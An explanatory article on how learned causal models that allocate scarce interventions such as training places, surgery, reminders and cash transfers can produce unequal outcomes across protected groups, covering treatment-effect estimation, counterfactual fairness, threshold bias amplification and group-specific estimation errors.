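# Unequal outcomes across protected groups when learned causal models guide decisions

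## What a causal model is and how it comes to make decisions

A causal model is a mathematical description of what affects what. It predicts the outcome if someone intervenes, for instance by offering a person a training course, an operation or a loan, whereas an ordinary predictive model predicts the outcome to expect from the person's features. Economists, statisticians and computer scientists fit causal models to administrative records and trial data, and an organisation can use the results to decide who gets which intervention.

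Those decisions can differ greatly between men and women, citizens and foreigners, or old and young people. Sex, nationality and age are protected attributes, which are characteristics on which law or ethics restricts unequal treatment. Causal models can produce these unequal decisions, and many researchers also use them to define what a fair decision is.

### From unemployment records to a training place

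In Switzerland, caseworkers at regional employment offices choose which unemployed people go on which programme. *From Average Effects to Targeted Assignment* (Mascolo, Bearth and colleagues, 2024) reports that the caseworker considers the person's background, work history and job preferences, typically makes the final decision, and can penalise someone who refuses to take part.

In *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning*, Bearth, Lechner and colleagues (2025) worked out how a causal model might make the same choice. Their data cover 64,262 people who were registered as unemployed in 2003, with the programme each one entered (if any) and the months each spent in work over the following 31 months. They fitted a causal forest, a large collection of decision trees that estimates how outcomes under each programme vary with people's characteristics, on 40% of the sample. For another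 40%, they used the forest to estimate each person's expected months in work with no programme and with each of five programmes. A search procedure then used these six scores to build one short decision tree, with cut-offs on age, past earnings and whether the person held a degree, chosen to make the average score as high as possible. The tree assigned 88.5% of people in the remaining fifth to computer courses and 11.5% to vocational ones. Their expected time in work was 17.9 months, against 14.5 under the caseworkers' assignments.

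Almost none of that gain came from the tree's targeting. The tree sent everyone to a programme, while the caseworkers, limited by budget and capacity, had sent only about a quarter of people. Putting the whole sample on a computer course would also have given 17.9 months. Mascolo and colleagues, using records from 2014 and 2015, found that a learned rule did not improve on the caseworkers' decisions when each programme had to keep its actual size. Results from Belgium look more promising. Cockx, Lechner and Bollens (2019), in *Priority to unemployed immigrants?*, simulated reassigning people by estimated individual gain and found that it increased time in employment by up to 20% over 30 months.

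When there is a single programme with too few places, the last step becomes a cut-off. Let D be 1 for a person who gets a place and 0 for a person who does not. An allocation rule assigns each person a value of D based on their features. *Causal Fairness for Outcome Control* (Plecko and Bareinboim, 2023) describes a rule that estimates each person's expected gain, excludes anyone not expected to benefit, and gives places to the rest in order from the largest gain until the places run out, with a lottery among people tied at the cut-off. If the estimates are right, no other rule using the same features produces more good outcomes from the same number of places.

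Caseworkers may ignore the ranking. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes a large pilot in which randomly chosen caseworkers had access to a tool that recommended programmes by estimated effect, but mostly disregarded it.

### What an estimated effect rests on

The expected gain has a precise definition. Each person has two potential outcomes: Y(1), the outcome with the course, and Y(0), the outcome without it. The person either takes the course or does not, so only one of the two ever comes to light. Let X stand for the person's features other than the protected attribute. The conditional treatment effect is the average difference among people who share the same features:

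τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x]

Many papers call this quantity CATE, and many models condition on the protected attribute as well. No data set contains the difference for any individual. What data can offer is a comparison between people:

E[Y | D = 1, X = x] − E[Y | D = 0, X = x]

Suppose that among people of one type, 60 in 100 found work after the course and 52 in 100 found work without it. The estimate for that type is 0.08, which equals τ(x) only if several assumptions hold.

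The hardest assumption to defend is usually that there is no hidden confounding. A confounder is a common cause of two variables, here taking the course and finding work. If caseworkers favour motivated people and motivation isn't recorded, the comparison mixes the effects of the course and of motivation. Random assignment removes this problem. *Assessing Disparate Impacts of Personalized Interventions* (Kallus and Zhou, 2019) could rely on it because the data come from a French trial that assigned job-seekers at random. The part of the data used in the paper covers about 7,950 people, of whom 3,385 were in a publicly run programme. The programme raised the rate of good outcomes by about 2.3 percentage points on average.

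The Swiss teams had no such lottery and must assume that the recorded features cover everything relevant. One known difficulty is that people with good prospects often find a job before a caseworker places them in training, so strong candidates are overrepresented in the untrained group. Both teams predict a start date for each untrained person and drop those who had left unemployment by then. Mascolo and colleagues concede that some bias probably remains.

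The data must also contain both treated and untreated people of every type, a condition called overlap. If everyone of some type took the course, there is nobody to compare them with. Bearth and colleagues removed 2,529 people, almost a tenth of the sample they used for fitting, for lack of comparable cases. One person's outcome must also not depend on who else got a place. Training programmes may well violate this condition when their graduates compete for the same vacancies.

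### Effects and risks

Most systems in public use take the simpler approach of estimating a risk score, the chance of a bad outcome, and serving the people with the highest scores. In the notation above, a risk rule serves people whose expected outcome without help, E[Y(0) | X = x], is below a threshold, while an effect rule serves people whose τ(x) is above a threshold.

A risk rule and an effect rule can pick different people for a course. Suppose one job-seeker has a 10% chance of finding work without the course and a 12% chance with it, while another has a 50% chance without it and a 65% chance with it. If there is only one place, a risk rule gives it to the first job-seeker, who is less likely to find work without the course. An effect rule gives it to the second, because the course raises that person's chance by 15 percentage points instead of 2.

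A US programme for unemployment claimants predicted how long each person would draw benefits, or how likely they were to exhaust them, and required people with high scores to attend employment and training services. Liu and colleagues review a 2003 evaluation that improved on other states' predictions but still found that predicted duration was generally unrelated to how much the services helped.

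An agency may still have reasons to rank people by risk instead of effect. It may think the worst-off have the strongest claim to help, however much they gain from it, and risk is much easier to estimate. Many deployed scores estimate neither cleanly, because developers fit them to E[Y | X = x] in historical records where some people had help and others had none. These scores depend on who got help in the past, and they become inaccurate when that changes.

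### Structural causal models and the three-step counterfactual

A model of τ(x) estimates how the course would affect people with characteristics x. Much of the fairness literature concerns a different question, which is how an applicant's record would look had the applicant been of another sex or nationality. To answer it, researchers use a structural causal model, a set of equations that each give one variable's value from its direct causes and an unobserved background term. The matching causal graph has an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects.

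A one-equation case is enough to show the method. Let A be the protected attribute, with A = 1 for members of one group and A = 0 for everyone else, and let T be a test score:

T = 70 − 8A + U

The background term U collects everything else that moves a person's score. Take someone with A = 1 and T = 68. The score this person would have had with A = 0 follows in three steps:

1. Abduction: recover the background term from the facts. Since 68 = 70 − 8 + U, U is 6.
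2. Action: replace whatever determines A with the setting A = 0, and leave the other equation alone.
3. Prediction: solve again with the same U. The score is 70 + 6 = 76.

*Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (Valério, Zerva and colleagues, 2026) applies the same steps to a tax-fraud example in which being a local adds 0.2 to income on a scale from 0 to 1. A local with an income of 0.9 would have an income of 0.7 as an immigrant. An auditor can then run the fraud classifier on both versions of the person and check whether its output stays the same, as the criterion called counterfactual fairness requires.

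According to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), the procedure that gives 76 defines the counterfactual rather than uncovering a fact about the person, and the answer depends heavily on the model, including how the background terms enter it. For example, suppose we replace the equation with T = 70 − 8A + (1 − 2A)U, so that whatever raises scores in one group lowers them in the other. If U is spread symmetrically around zero, both equations give the same distribution of scores in each group, and no amount of data on A and T can tell them apart. But the second equation gives this person U = −6 and a counterfactual score of 64. Few people would find that equation plausible, but ruling it out takes background knowledge in addition to the scores. Plecko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, cite a general theorem that observational data alone almost never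 determine counterfactuals.

A structural model requires more input than a model of τ(x). Someone has to supply the graph, either from expert knowledge or from an algorithm that searches the data for plausible graphs, and individual counterfactuals also require assumptions about the equations. The two approaches are otherwise closely related. Replacing the equation for D with D = 1 and solving for Y gives Y(1). *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) describes the structural and potential-outcome frameworks as formally equivalent under common assumptions, and Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, find that they often lead to compatible insights.

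### The standard graph

Drawing every arrow among dozens of variables is rarely realistic. Plecko and Bareinboim therefore group the variables into a template called the standard fairness model. Its version for decisions has five nodes. The template splits the other features X into confounders Z and mediators W.

| Node | Role | In the training example | Arrows to |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Protected attribute | Nationality | W, D, Y |
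| Z | Confounders: may be associated with A, but A does not cause them | Age | W, D, Y |
| W | Mediators: A may affect them, and they pass the effect on | Schooling, past earnings | D, Y |
| D | Decision | A place on the course | Y |
| Y | Outcome | Being in work | none |

A dashed double-headed arrow between A and Z shows that they may also share unobserved causes. Which variables count as confounders depends on the relation being studied. Z confounds the relation between the attribute and the outcome. For the effect of the course on finding work, A, Z and W can all be confounders, because each may influence both who gets a place and who finds work.

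An arrow in the graph stands for a possible effect, and the true effect may be zero. Leaving an arrow out is a stronger assumption. For example, the template has no dashed arrow between D and Y, which means it assumes there is no hidden confounding between them.

### Comparing decisions across groups

Demographic parity holds when each group receives the favourable decision at the same rate, so that P(D = 1 | A = 0) = P(D = 1 | A = 1). Bearth and colleagues adopt it for training programmes, but point out that it makes little sense for a local-language course when one group consists of native speakers.

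Equalized odds takes account of who merits the decision. It requires that people whose true outcome is good receive the favourable decision at the same rate in every group, and the same must hold for people whose true outcome is bad. For a loan, the true outcome might be repayment. For a training place, Kallus and Zhou argue, it is whether the person is a responder, someone who would find work with the course but not without it. Nobody can observe both of a person's potential outcomes, so an auditor cannot count errors as with an ordinary classifier.

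The other two terms come from discrimination law. Disparate treatment is treating people differently because of a protected attribute. Disparate impact occurs when a rule that is neutral on its face leaves one protected group worse off, and it is unlawful only if it is unjustified. *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley, 2017) gives the technical versions separate names. "Treatment parity" means that a rule does not take the protected attribute as an input, and "impact parity" means that groups receive favourable decisions at equal rates. The paper uses separate names because a rule can meet the technical condition and still violate the corresponding law.

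### Why deleting the attribute is not enough

Treatment parity is easy to achieve by deleting the protected attribute A from the inputs. In the standard graph, this removes the arrow from A to the decision D, but leaves the path from A to D through the mediators W and the association between A and D through the confounders Z.

Suppose a college admits everyone with a test score T of at least 70 and never records A. Applicants with A = 0 get in if U is at least 0, while applicants with A = 1 need a U of at least 8. So when U is at least 0 but less than 8, the college admits applicants with A = 0 and refuses those with A = 1, even though its rule doesn't use group membership.

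Lipton and colleagues show that if the remaining features determine the attribute, so that A = g(X) for some function g, then any rule f(X, A) can be rewritten as f(X, g(X)), which uses X alone and makes identical decisions. Usually the features reveal the attribute only in part, and the results can then be stranger. In a simulation of 2,000 job applicants, past hiring had depended only on work experience, which averaged about 11 years for men and 5 for women. The researchers trained a classifier to hire men and women at nearly equal rates without using sex as an input at the moment of decision. The classifier did this by favoring applicants with long hair, which benefited some long-haired men and led it to reject some short-haired women whom the unconstrained classifier would have hired.

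The same persistence appears in real data from the Swiss records. Bearth and colleagues used Cramér's V, which is 0 when there is no association and 1 when it is perfect, to measure how strongly programme assignment depended on gender and nationality. The figure was 0.459 with both attributes among the tree's inputs. Without them it fell to 0.266, still about four times the 0.065 of the caseworkers' own assignments. Age, past earnings and degrees differ between the groups, and the forest had also used gender and nationality to compute the scores from which the tree was built. When the researchers counted employment only in the second year after the programme began, or only in months 20 to 31, the allocation was less equal without the two attributes than with them. They suspect that the remaining features acted as proxies that were less fair than gender and nationality themselves.

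## How an accurate model can still treat groups unequally

Even a model that estimates τ(x) exactly for every type of person can lead an organisation to serve one group far more often than another. The groups may differ in how much they gain, the yes-or-no decision is cruder than the score behind it, and somebody has to choose what the score measures. Any of these can create or widen a gap between groups.

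### Scarce places and unequal gains

Suppose an organisation can serve at most a share b of the people it considers. Under an allocation rule D, the average outcome is

E[Y] = E[Y(0)] + E[D · τ(X)]

The first term is the average outcome if nobody gets a place, which doesn't depend on the rule. The second adds up the expected gains of the people who do get one. The rule described earlier from *Causal Fairness for Outcome Control*, which serves people in order of expected gain, maximizes this total while keeping P(D = 1) at or below b. Plecko and Bareinboim write it as a single cut-off c on τ(x), which rises from zero until the people above it no longer outnumber the places. Any other way of filling the same places would serve someone with a gain below c ahead of someone with a gain above it, and swapping the two would raise the total.

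Apart from ties, the share of group a that gets a place is P(τ(X) > c | A = a). The cut-off is the same for everyone, so the groups' rates are equal only if the same share of each group has a gain above c, which maximising the total benefit does not ensure.

The paper's running example is an imaginary clinic that must decide which cancer patients to operate on. Half of the patients are men and half are women, and a biopsy gives each patient's severity w on a scale from 0 to 1. The equations imply that a patient's chance of surviving for two years is 0.5 − w/5 without surgery and 0.5 + 2w/15 with it. The benefit is the difference:

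τ(w) = (0.5 + 2w/15) − (0.5 − w/5) = w/3

A man and a woman with the same severity therefore gain equally from surgery, but the men are more severely ill on average. The share of men with severity of at most w is w², and the share of women is 1 − (1 − w)², so average severity is 2/3 for men and 1/3 for women. The paper attributes this difference to regular screening tests, which lead doctors to find women's cancers earlier.

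In the two groups together, severity is spread evenly from 0 to 1. A clinic that can operate on half of its patients will therefore choose those with w above 1/2, which means a benefit above 1/6. The surgery rates follow from the severity formulas:

- Men: 1 − (1/2)² = 75%
- Women: (1 − 1/2)² = 25%

This rule does not use sex as an input, and the entire 50-percentage-point gap comes from the difference in severity. Men and women with the same level of benefit have the same chance of surgery, so the rule meets the criterion called benefit fairness.

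The gap also depends on how scarce surgery is. With a severity cut-off of s, the clinic operates on a fraction 1 − s² of men and (1 − s)² of women.

| Share of all patients who have surgery | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19% | 1% |
| 50% | 75% | 25% |
| 90% | 99% | 81% |

The gap between men's and women's surgery rates, in percentage points, is largest when the clinic can operate on half of its patients. But the ratio between the rates keeps growing as surgery becomes scarcer. When the clinic can operate on only 10% of patients, a man is 19 times as likely as a woman to have an operation. If it could operate on everyone, the gap would disappear.

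In this example, fewer people would survive if the clinic closed the gap without adding places. Among 500 men and 500 women, the rule that maximises benefit leads to 125 more survivors than no surgery. Operating on the sickest half of each sex instead would lead to about 116 more than no surgery.

Which group survives more often depends on how surgery affects survival, as well as on how often each group receives it. Without any surgery, 36.7% of the men and 43.3% of the women would survive. Under the rule that maximises benefit, survival rises to 56.1% for men and 48.9% for women. This reversal depends on an odd feature of the equations: severely ill patients are more likely to survive after an operation than mildly ill ones. If severe cancer remained more dangerous than mild cancer after surgery, women could still survive more often than men with surgery rates unchanged.

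A gap can also appear when groups have the same average gain. Suppose that everyone in one group would gain 10 points from a course, while in another group half would gain 4 points and half would gain 16, so the average is 10 in both. If places go only to people who would gain at least 12 points, nobody in the first group gets a place and half of the second group does.

People's judgement of such a gap will often depend on why the gains differ. A lower surgery rate for women hardly seems unjust if doctors caught their cancers early. But a training course may do little for foreign job-seekers because employers turn them down with or without the certificate. In that case their τ(x) really is low, and an accurate model will estimate it as low. A rule that maximises total employment will then give them the lowest priority for the course because employers discriminate against them.

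### How a cut-off can widen a small gap

Many organisations apply their cut-off to a predicted outcome instead of an estimated benefit. The cut-off can then turn a tiny difference between groups into a total one. *Mind the Gap* (Plecko and Bareinboim, 2024) illustrates this with an imaginary company that automates its hiring. In the company's last hiring round, managers hired 49% of the women who applied and 51% of the men. Half of the applicants were women, and sex is the only feature on record.

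The company fits a score S, the estimated chance that managers would have hired the applicant. The score is 0.49 for every woman and 0.51 for every man, and both numbers are exactly right. The company then hires everyone with a score of at least 0.5, which means all of the men and none of the women. A gap of 2 percentage points in the scores becomes a gap of 100 percentage points in hiring rates.

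The cut-off of 0.5 is the standard choice because it gives the most accurate yes-or-no predictions. Predicting "not hired" for every woman is right 51% of the time. But using the cut-off is only slightly more accurate than drawing lots. If the company hired a random 49% of women and 51% of men, its decisions would match the managers' 50.02% of the time, compared with 51% using the cut-off. The company would hire the same number of people either way.

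To measure the effect of the cut-off, the paper defines the margin complement, M, as the decision minus the score:

M = D − S, where D = 1 if S is at least the cut-off t, and D = 0 otherwise

For each man in the example, M is 1 − 0.51 = 0.49. For each woman, it is 0 − 0.49 = −0.49. Since D equals S + M, the gap in decisions splits into two parts:

P(D = 1 | A = 1) − P(D = 1 | A = 0) = (E[S | A = 1] − E[S | A = 0]) + (E[M | A = 1] − E[M | A = 0])

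With A = 1 for men, the gap of 1.00 in the hiring example is the sum of two parts, 0.02 and 0.98. If the score is accurate, the first part equals the gap in the outcome that the score predicts, which here is the managers' decisions. The organisation inherits that part from the world. The cut-off adds the second part. The paper uses the term "bias amplification" when a cut-off makes a gap larger and "bias amelioration" when it makes a gap smaller.

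The same split applies to each causal path in the standard graph: the direct arrow from the protected attribute, the path through the mediators, and the association through the confounders. Plecko and Bareinboim prove that, if the graph is right, the attribute affects an accurate score along each path exactly as much as it affects the real outcome. An auditor can therefore divide a gap into six pieces, an inherited one and an added one for each path. Someone then has to decide whether an organisation that is allowed to pass on an inherited difference is also allowed to enlarge it. Plecko and Bareinboim frame this as a choice between weak and strong business necessity.

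A cut-off can shrink a gap when few people's scores lie near it. Suppose everyone in one group scores 0.6 and everyone in another scores 0.9. With a cut-off of 0.5, everyone in both groups gets a favourable decision, so the 30-point gap disappears. The margin complement is 0.4 in the first group and 0.1 in the second, so the added part of the gap is −0.3, which cancels the inherited part.

Most real scores are more spread out than in these examples. Suppose that one group's scores are spread evenly between 0.30 and 0.70 and another's between 0.32 and 0.72. With a cut-off of 0.5, 50% of the first group and 55% of the second get a favourable decision, so a 2-point gap in scores becomes a 5-point gap in decisions. With a cut-off of 0.25, everyone gets a favourable decision and there is no gap in decisions. If the scores covered nearly the whole range from 0 to 1, a 2-point shift would move only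 about 2% of people across the cut-off, so the gap in decisions would also be about 2 points.

Small gaps therefore widen most when scores bunch together near the cut-off. This tends to happen when the features reveal little about individuals, as with the hiring company, which had only one feature. If scores were always 0 or 1 and always right, rounding would change nothing, so M would be zero for everyone and the gap in decisions would equal the gap in outcomes. Knowing more about each applicant can reduce amplification, but it cannot remove the inherited part.

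Something similar happens when the cut-off applies to τ(x). In the surgery example, the average benefit is 22 percentage points for men and 11 for women. The surgery rates differ by much more, at 75% for men and 25% for women.

The paper also applies the method to three real data sets, with an invented decision for each one.

| Records | Decision | Inherited part | Part added by the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
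| Intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital (MIMIC-IV) | Keep in the most acute unit the half of patients with the highest predicted risk of dying in hospital or staying over 10 days | The direct path favours White over Black patients | Widens the gap along the direct path; also differs from zero along the other two paths |
| People in Broward County, Florida, with a COMPAS reoffending score | Detain those with a predicted chance of reoffending within two years above 50% | No significant direct effect of race on actual reoffending | Pronounced along all three paths |
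| US government employees in 2018 Census data | Give a starting bonus to those with a predicted chance above 50% of earning more than the $50,000 median | The direct path and the path through mediators favour men | Widens the gap along the direct path; not significant through mediators |

These results make it plausible that amplification occurs outside contrived examples, but not all of them isolate it. Race has a significant direct effect on the COMPAS score but no significant direct effect on actual reoffending, so part of that gap comes from the score itself, before any cut-off is applied.

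In the hospital data, Plecko and Bareinboim find negative effects along the paths through mediators and confounders, and they take this to mean that Black patients are more likely to get acute care for those reasons. But by their own definitions, a negative effect there favours White patients, and they interpret the Census result that way, as favouring men. The finding for the direct path doesn't depend on how these effects are interpreted.

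In both the hospital and the COMPAS data, a small minority of people account for much of the direct-path result. In the hospital data, these people have large margin complements. A group average can hide this concentration, so the paper recommends examining how much each person in the sample contributes.

### Ranking by need or by benefit

An organisation also has to choose between ranking people by need, as a risk rule does, and ranking them by benefit, as an effect rule does. In the surgery example, both rules select the same 75% of men and 25% of women, because the sickest patients, who are the least likely to survive without surgery, also gain the most from it. The choice matters when the worst-off people gain less than others, as in two large experiments on student aid and cash transfers.

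*Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2023) studied reminders to renew applications for US federal student aid. The City University of New York and ideas42, a non-profit that applies behavioural science, had tested the reminders in an experiment at community colleges in 2017 and 2018. In 2017 the experiment covered 25,167 students who had not renewed by February. A random half received extra emails and text messages before the June priority deadline, and the rest received only the college's usual emails. Of the students who received the extra messages, 43% filed by the deadline, compared with 37% of the rest.

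The researchers then asked which students should get the messages if only half of them could. Because the messages had been assigned at random, they could estimate how many students would have filed if any given ranking had been used to choose that half. They built each ranking on nine-tenths of the data and tested it on the remaining tenth, repeating this process ten times.

| Who gets the reminders | Share filing by the deadline | Share of the full gain |
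|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 36.5% | 0% |
| The half least likely to file without one | About 38.5% | Less than a third |
| A random half | About 40% | 50% |
| The half with the largest effects in a causal forest | 41.2% | 68% |
| The half with the largest effects in a simpler model | About 41.7% | 75% |

Ranking by need did worse than choosing students at random. The on-time filing rate rose by about 4 percentage points among the students it selected, compared with more than 9 points among those the causal forest selected. In a cohort of 25,000, that amounts to about 500 extra students filing on time with ranking by need and nearly 1,200 with the causal forest.

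The simpler model in the last row helps explain why. It assumes that a reminder multiplies every student's odds of filing by the same factor. If the factor is 1.5, a student with a 50% chance of filing moves to 60%, while one with a 5% chance moves only to about 7% and one with a 90% chance only to about 93%. The students in the middle gain the most because a small push can decide whether they file. The best ranking in the experiment put these students first and those least likely to file last.

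The choice of ranking therefore determines whether reminders go to students who are close to filing or to those who are far from it. Students who had dropped out by the time of the reminders benefited, but less than enrolled students did. Athey and colleagues compare the rankings by how many students file in total, not by how many men and women or members of each ethnic group would get a reminder. Age was among the variables the causal forest used most to separate larger effects from smaller ones, so ranking students by benefit may well treat age groups differently. The stakes are low in this case because reminders are cheap and the researchers found no sign that reminders put anyone off filing, so a college could simply send them to everyone.

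Giving cash to everyone is much more expensive. *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation* (Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues, 2022) uses an experiment in western Kenya by GiveDirectly, a charity that Niehaus co-founded. The charity gave about $1,000, equal to 75% of average yearly household spending, to every household with a thatched roof in randomly chosen villages. The analysis covers 4,749 eligible households from villages with and without transfers. Surveyors interviewed them beforehand and again 9 to 31 months after the payments were scheduled to start.

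The researchers used 16 characteristics recorded at the start, such as household size and livestock, to predict how well off each household would be without the money and how much it would gain from it. They then compared the half of households that were worst off per person with the half that gained the most. They chose these halves separately for each outcome, and a household could belong to both. The figures below are in US dollars adjusted for local prices.

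| Outcome | Per person without the transfer: worst-off half | Per person without the transfer: highest-gain half | Gain per household: worst-off half | Gain per household: highest-gain half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption | 503 | 911 | 247 | 405 |
| Assets | 53 | 336 | 154 | 188 |
| Income | 170 | 323 | 79 | 94 |

For consumption, ranking by benefit instead of need would raise the average gain by 64%, but the money would go to households that were already much better off. The evidence for assets and income is weak, because gaps in gains of the size in the table could easily arise by chance even if every household gained equally. The evidence for consumption is stronger, although the researchers' preferred 95% interval for the difference in gains narrowly includes zero.

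The two rankings also favour different kinds of people. The worst-off households were more likely to have a young or old head, while middle-aged heads were more common among those that gained the most. Households headed by widows, and those with few or no working-age adults, gained less from the money. Ranking by benefit would therefore tend to move cash away from widows and older people, even if no rule mentioned sex or age. Haushofer and colleagues warn that the same could happen to women and to ethnic or religious minorities elsewhere, if discrimination prevents them from making full use of the money. The villages were ethnically and religiously homogeneous, so the experiment couldn't test this for minorities.

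The size of the trade-off depends on how the researchers measure benefit. Household size was the best predictor of both need and gain, since larger households were better off per person and also gained more in total. But each household received the same sum, so a large household shared its gain among more people. The half with the largest predicted gains increased its total spending on food by about twice as much as the worst-off half, but the worst-off half gained as much on an index of food security based on questions such as how often family members skipped meals. The researchers prefer total spending because the transfer went to the household as a whole. An agency that cares about whether each person has enough to eat might reasonably prefer the index.

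An organisation doesn't have to rank by need alone or benefit alone. It can use a function V to convert a person's outcome into a measure of welfare, and rank people by the welfare that a place or a payment adds:

V(Y(0) + τ) − V(Y(0))

In practice, estimates replace Y(0) and τ. If V is a straight line, the ranking is the same as ranking by benefit. If V flattens as outcomes improve, a given gain counts for more when it goes to someone who is worse off. The more sharply V flattens, the closer the ranking usually comes to one based on need. For the two job-seekers described earlier, the course would raise the worse-off person's chance of work by 2 percentage points and the other's by 15. An agency would give the worse-off person the place only if it valued each point that person gained at more than 7.5 times a point gained by the other.

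In the published version of the Kenyan study, also called *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation*, Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2025) conclude that ranking by need alone is unattractive unless the decision-maker has "extremely redistributive" preferences. Their conclusion concerns one programme and standard measures of total welfare, which count gains to individual households and give no separate weight to equality between men and women or between age groups. A ranking by added welfare can use both need and benefit, so the conclusion doesn't imply that ranking by benefit alone is best. The pattern may also differ in other programmes. The 2022 version cites a study of cash transfers in Niger that found no trade-off between need and benefit.

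A low estimated benefit can also be a reason to change what an organisation offers. Athey and colleagues suggest using the estimates to find students whom the current reminders don't help, and designing something better for them. Haushofer and colleagues suggest giving the poorest households in Kenya larger or longer-lasting support, and removing the barriers that limit what those households can do with the money.

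## How estimation errors fall more heavily on some groups

All the gaps described so far would appear even if every estimate of τ(x) were exact. Real estimates also contain errors, which affect some groups more than others. More data reduces only some of these errors, so an organisation needs to know which kind it has.

### Small groups

Suppose a course raises the chance of finding work by 5 percentage points in each of two groups. An agency tests it on 1,600 people from one group and 100 from the other, sending a random half of each group on the course. If about half of people find work without the course, the standard error of the estimated effect (the typical size of the error due to chance) is 2.5 percentage points for the large group and 10 for the small one. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so a sample 16 times as large has a quarter of the error.

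The large group's estimate will be negative about 2% of the time, and the small group's about 31% of the time. A rule that excludes anyone not expected to benefit would exclude the small group in nearly one trial in three, even though the course helps both groups equally.

Noise can also favour the small group. If other applicants gain more and the cut-off is 0.10, neither group should get a place. The small group's estimate still exceeds that cut-off 31% of the time, compared with 2% for the large group. In both cases, the decision about the small group depends more on who happened to be in the trial.

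The usual remedy is regularisation, which stops a model from fitting chance patterns. For effect estimates, it often means pulling each group's estimate towards the overall average. A standard formula gives a group's own estimate the weight v/(v + s²), where s is its standard error and v is the variance of the true effects across groups. If v is 0.05², the large group's own estimate gets a weight of 0.8 and the small group's gets 0.2. The rest of the weight goes to the overall average, which is determined almost entirely by the large group.

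The table keeps the large group's true effect at 0.05 and varies the small group's.

| Small group's true effect | Mistake | Chance using its own data alone | Chance after pulling towards the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | The estimate is negative, so the group gets no places | 31% | 5% |
| −0.05 | The estimate is positive, so the group gets a harmful course | 31% | 79% |
| 0.15 | The estimate is below a cut-off of 0.10, so the group gets no places | 31% | 79% |

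Regularisation helps a small group a great deal if the group responds like the majority, but a group that responds differently will probably get the decision that suits the majority. A causal forest has a similar but less visible effect, because it separates out a type of person only where the data contain enough people of that type.

*Detecting and Mitigating Group Bias in Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (Persson, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical health agency that uses vaccine trials to decide where to concentrate its outreach. If African Americans are underrepresented in the trials and would benefit more than average, a model fitted to the trial data pulls their estimated benefit down towards everyone else's, and the agency directs too little outreach to them. Adding group membership to the inputs may not help, since regularisation can discard it. Fitting a separate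 model for each group makes the estimates noisier.

### Confounding that differs by group

A larger sample does not remove hidden confounding. If past caseworkers chose people differently in different groups, the resulting error also differs by group, and it can make an estimate too high or too low.

In another example, a course again adds 5 percentage points to everyone's chance of finding work. Half of each group is motivated, but the records don't include motivation. Without the course, 60% of motivated people and 40% of the others find work. Caseworkers send half of each group on the course.

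| Who got the places | In work after the course | In work without it | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| People chosen without regard to motivation | 55% | 50% | +5 points |
| 80% motivated people | 61% | 44% | +17 points |
| 80% unmotivated people | 49% | 56% | −7 points |

Suppose caseworkers ignored motivation when assigning citizens to the course but required proof of it from foreigners. A model would then estimate that foreigners gain more than three times as much as citizens. If caseworkers had instead assigned the foreigners who were hardest to place, the model would estimate that the course harms foreigners. An auditor who doesn't know how caseworkers chose participants can't tell which group the error favours.

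*Fairness through Causal Awareness* (Madras, Creager and colleagues, 2019) was an early attempt to deal with hidden confounding and a protected attribute together. In its model, an unobserved variable and the protected attribute A both influence the decision D and the outcome Y, and the recorded features X imperfectly reflect the unobserved variable. One set of neural networks learns how the two causes produce X, D and Y. Another estimates a range of likely values for the unobserved variable from a person's X, or in one version from both X and A.

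The researchers tested it on records from a US programme that offered child care and home visits to premature babies with low birth weight. The protected attribute was the mother's race, coded as White or non-White. They hid birth weight from the models and simulated the treatments and outcomes, so they knew how each child would do with and without the programme. This let them compute an accuracy gap:

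accuracy gap = |Acc₁ − Acc₀|

Here Acc₁ is the share of people with A = 1 for whom the rule picks the better of the two options, and Acc₀ is the same share among people with A = 0.

The gap was about 3.0 percentage points for the new model, 3.3 for a similar causal model that treated race as just another feature, and 3.4 and 4.2 for two ordinary predictive networks. When the researchers also hid head size and weeks of prematurity, the best remaining clues to birth weight, the gap grew by roughly half in every model, to about 4.7 points in the new one. The new model's decisions also got worse overall, with the average shortfall from the best possible outcome rising from 0.19 to 0.55.

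These improvements are modest, and the simulated problem is an easy one because birth weight shifts the chance of treatment by the same amount in both racial groups, apart from a limit that keeps probabilities between 0 and 1. The test therefore provides little evidence about cases like the caseworkers above, who select on motivation in only one group. The method also needs at least one recorded proxy for every hidden confounder. Without one, the effect isn't identifiable, and Madras and colleagues describe the consequences for fairness as an open problem.

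The accuracy gap treats trivial and serious mistakes alike and ignores the direction of mistakes. If a rule wrongly denies help to 10% of one group and gives useless help to 10% of another, the gap is zero. Outside a simulation, an auditor can only estimate the gap, using the same kind of model that is being audited.

### Outcomes that mean different things in different groups

A model can also correctly estimate an effect on the wrong outcome. The best-known case involves a predictive model rather than a causal one. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer and colleagues studied a tool that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. It predicted medical costs as a stand-in for medical need. The health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, so Black patients were sicker than White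 patients with the same score.

Estimating a treatment's effect instead of predicting risk removes some distortions caused by errors in the records. Suppose the records understate one group's outcomes by the same amount with and without treatment. That amount cancels when the model subtracts the outcome without treatment, Y(0), from the outcome with it, Y(1), so the estimated effect is right even though a risk score from the same records would be wrong.

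A proportional error in measuring an outcome carries over into the estimated effect. Suppose a care programme cuts episodes of illness from 50 to 40 per 100 people in each of two groups. In one group, 90% of episodes lead to a hospital bill. In the other, only 60% do, because its members have less access to care. Bills fall from 45 to 36 in the first group and from 30 to 24 in the second. A model that counts bills therefore estimates 9 episodes avoided in the first group and 6 in the second, although the true figure is 10 in both. An organisation that requires at least 7 would exclude the group with less access to care.

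The error grows if the programme also changes what gets recorded. Suppose it helps people in the second group to see a doctor, so that 80% of their remaining episodes now lead to a bill. Their bills rise from 30 to 32, so the programme appears to have caused 2 episodes when it actually prevented 10. Judged by bills, this group seems to be the one to leave out, even though the programme improved both their health and their access to care.

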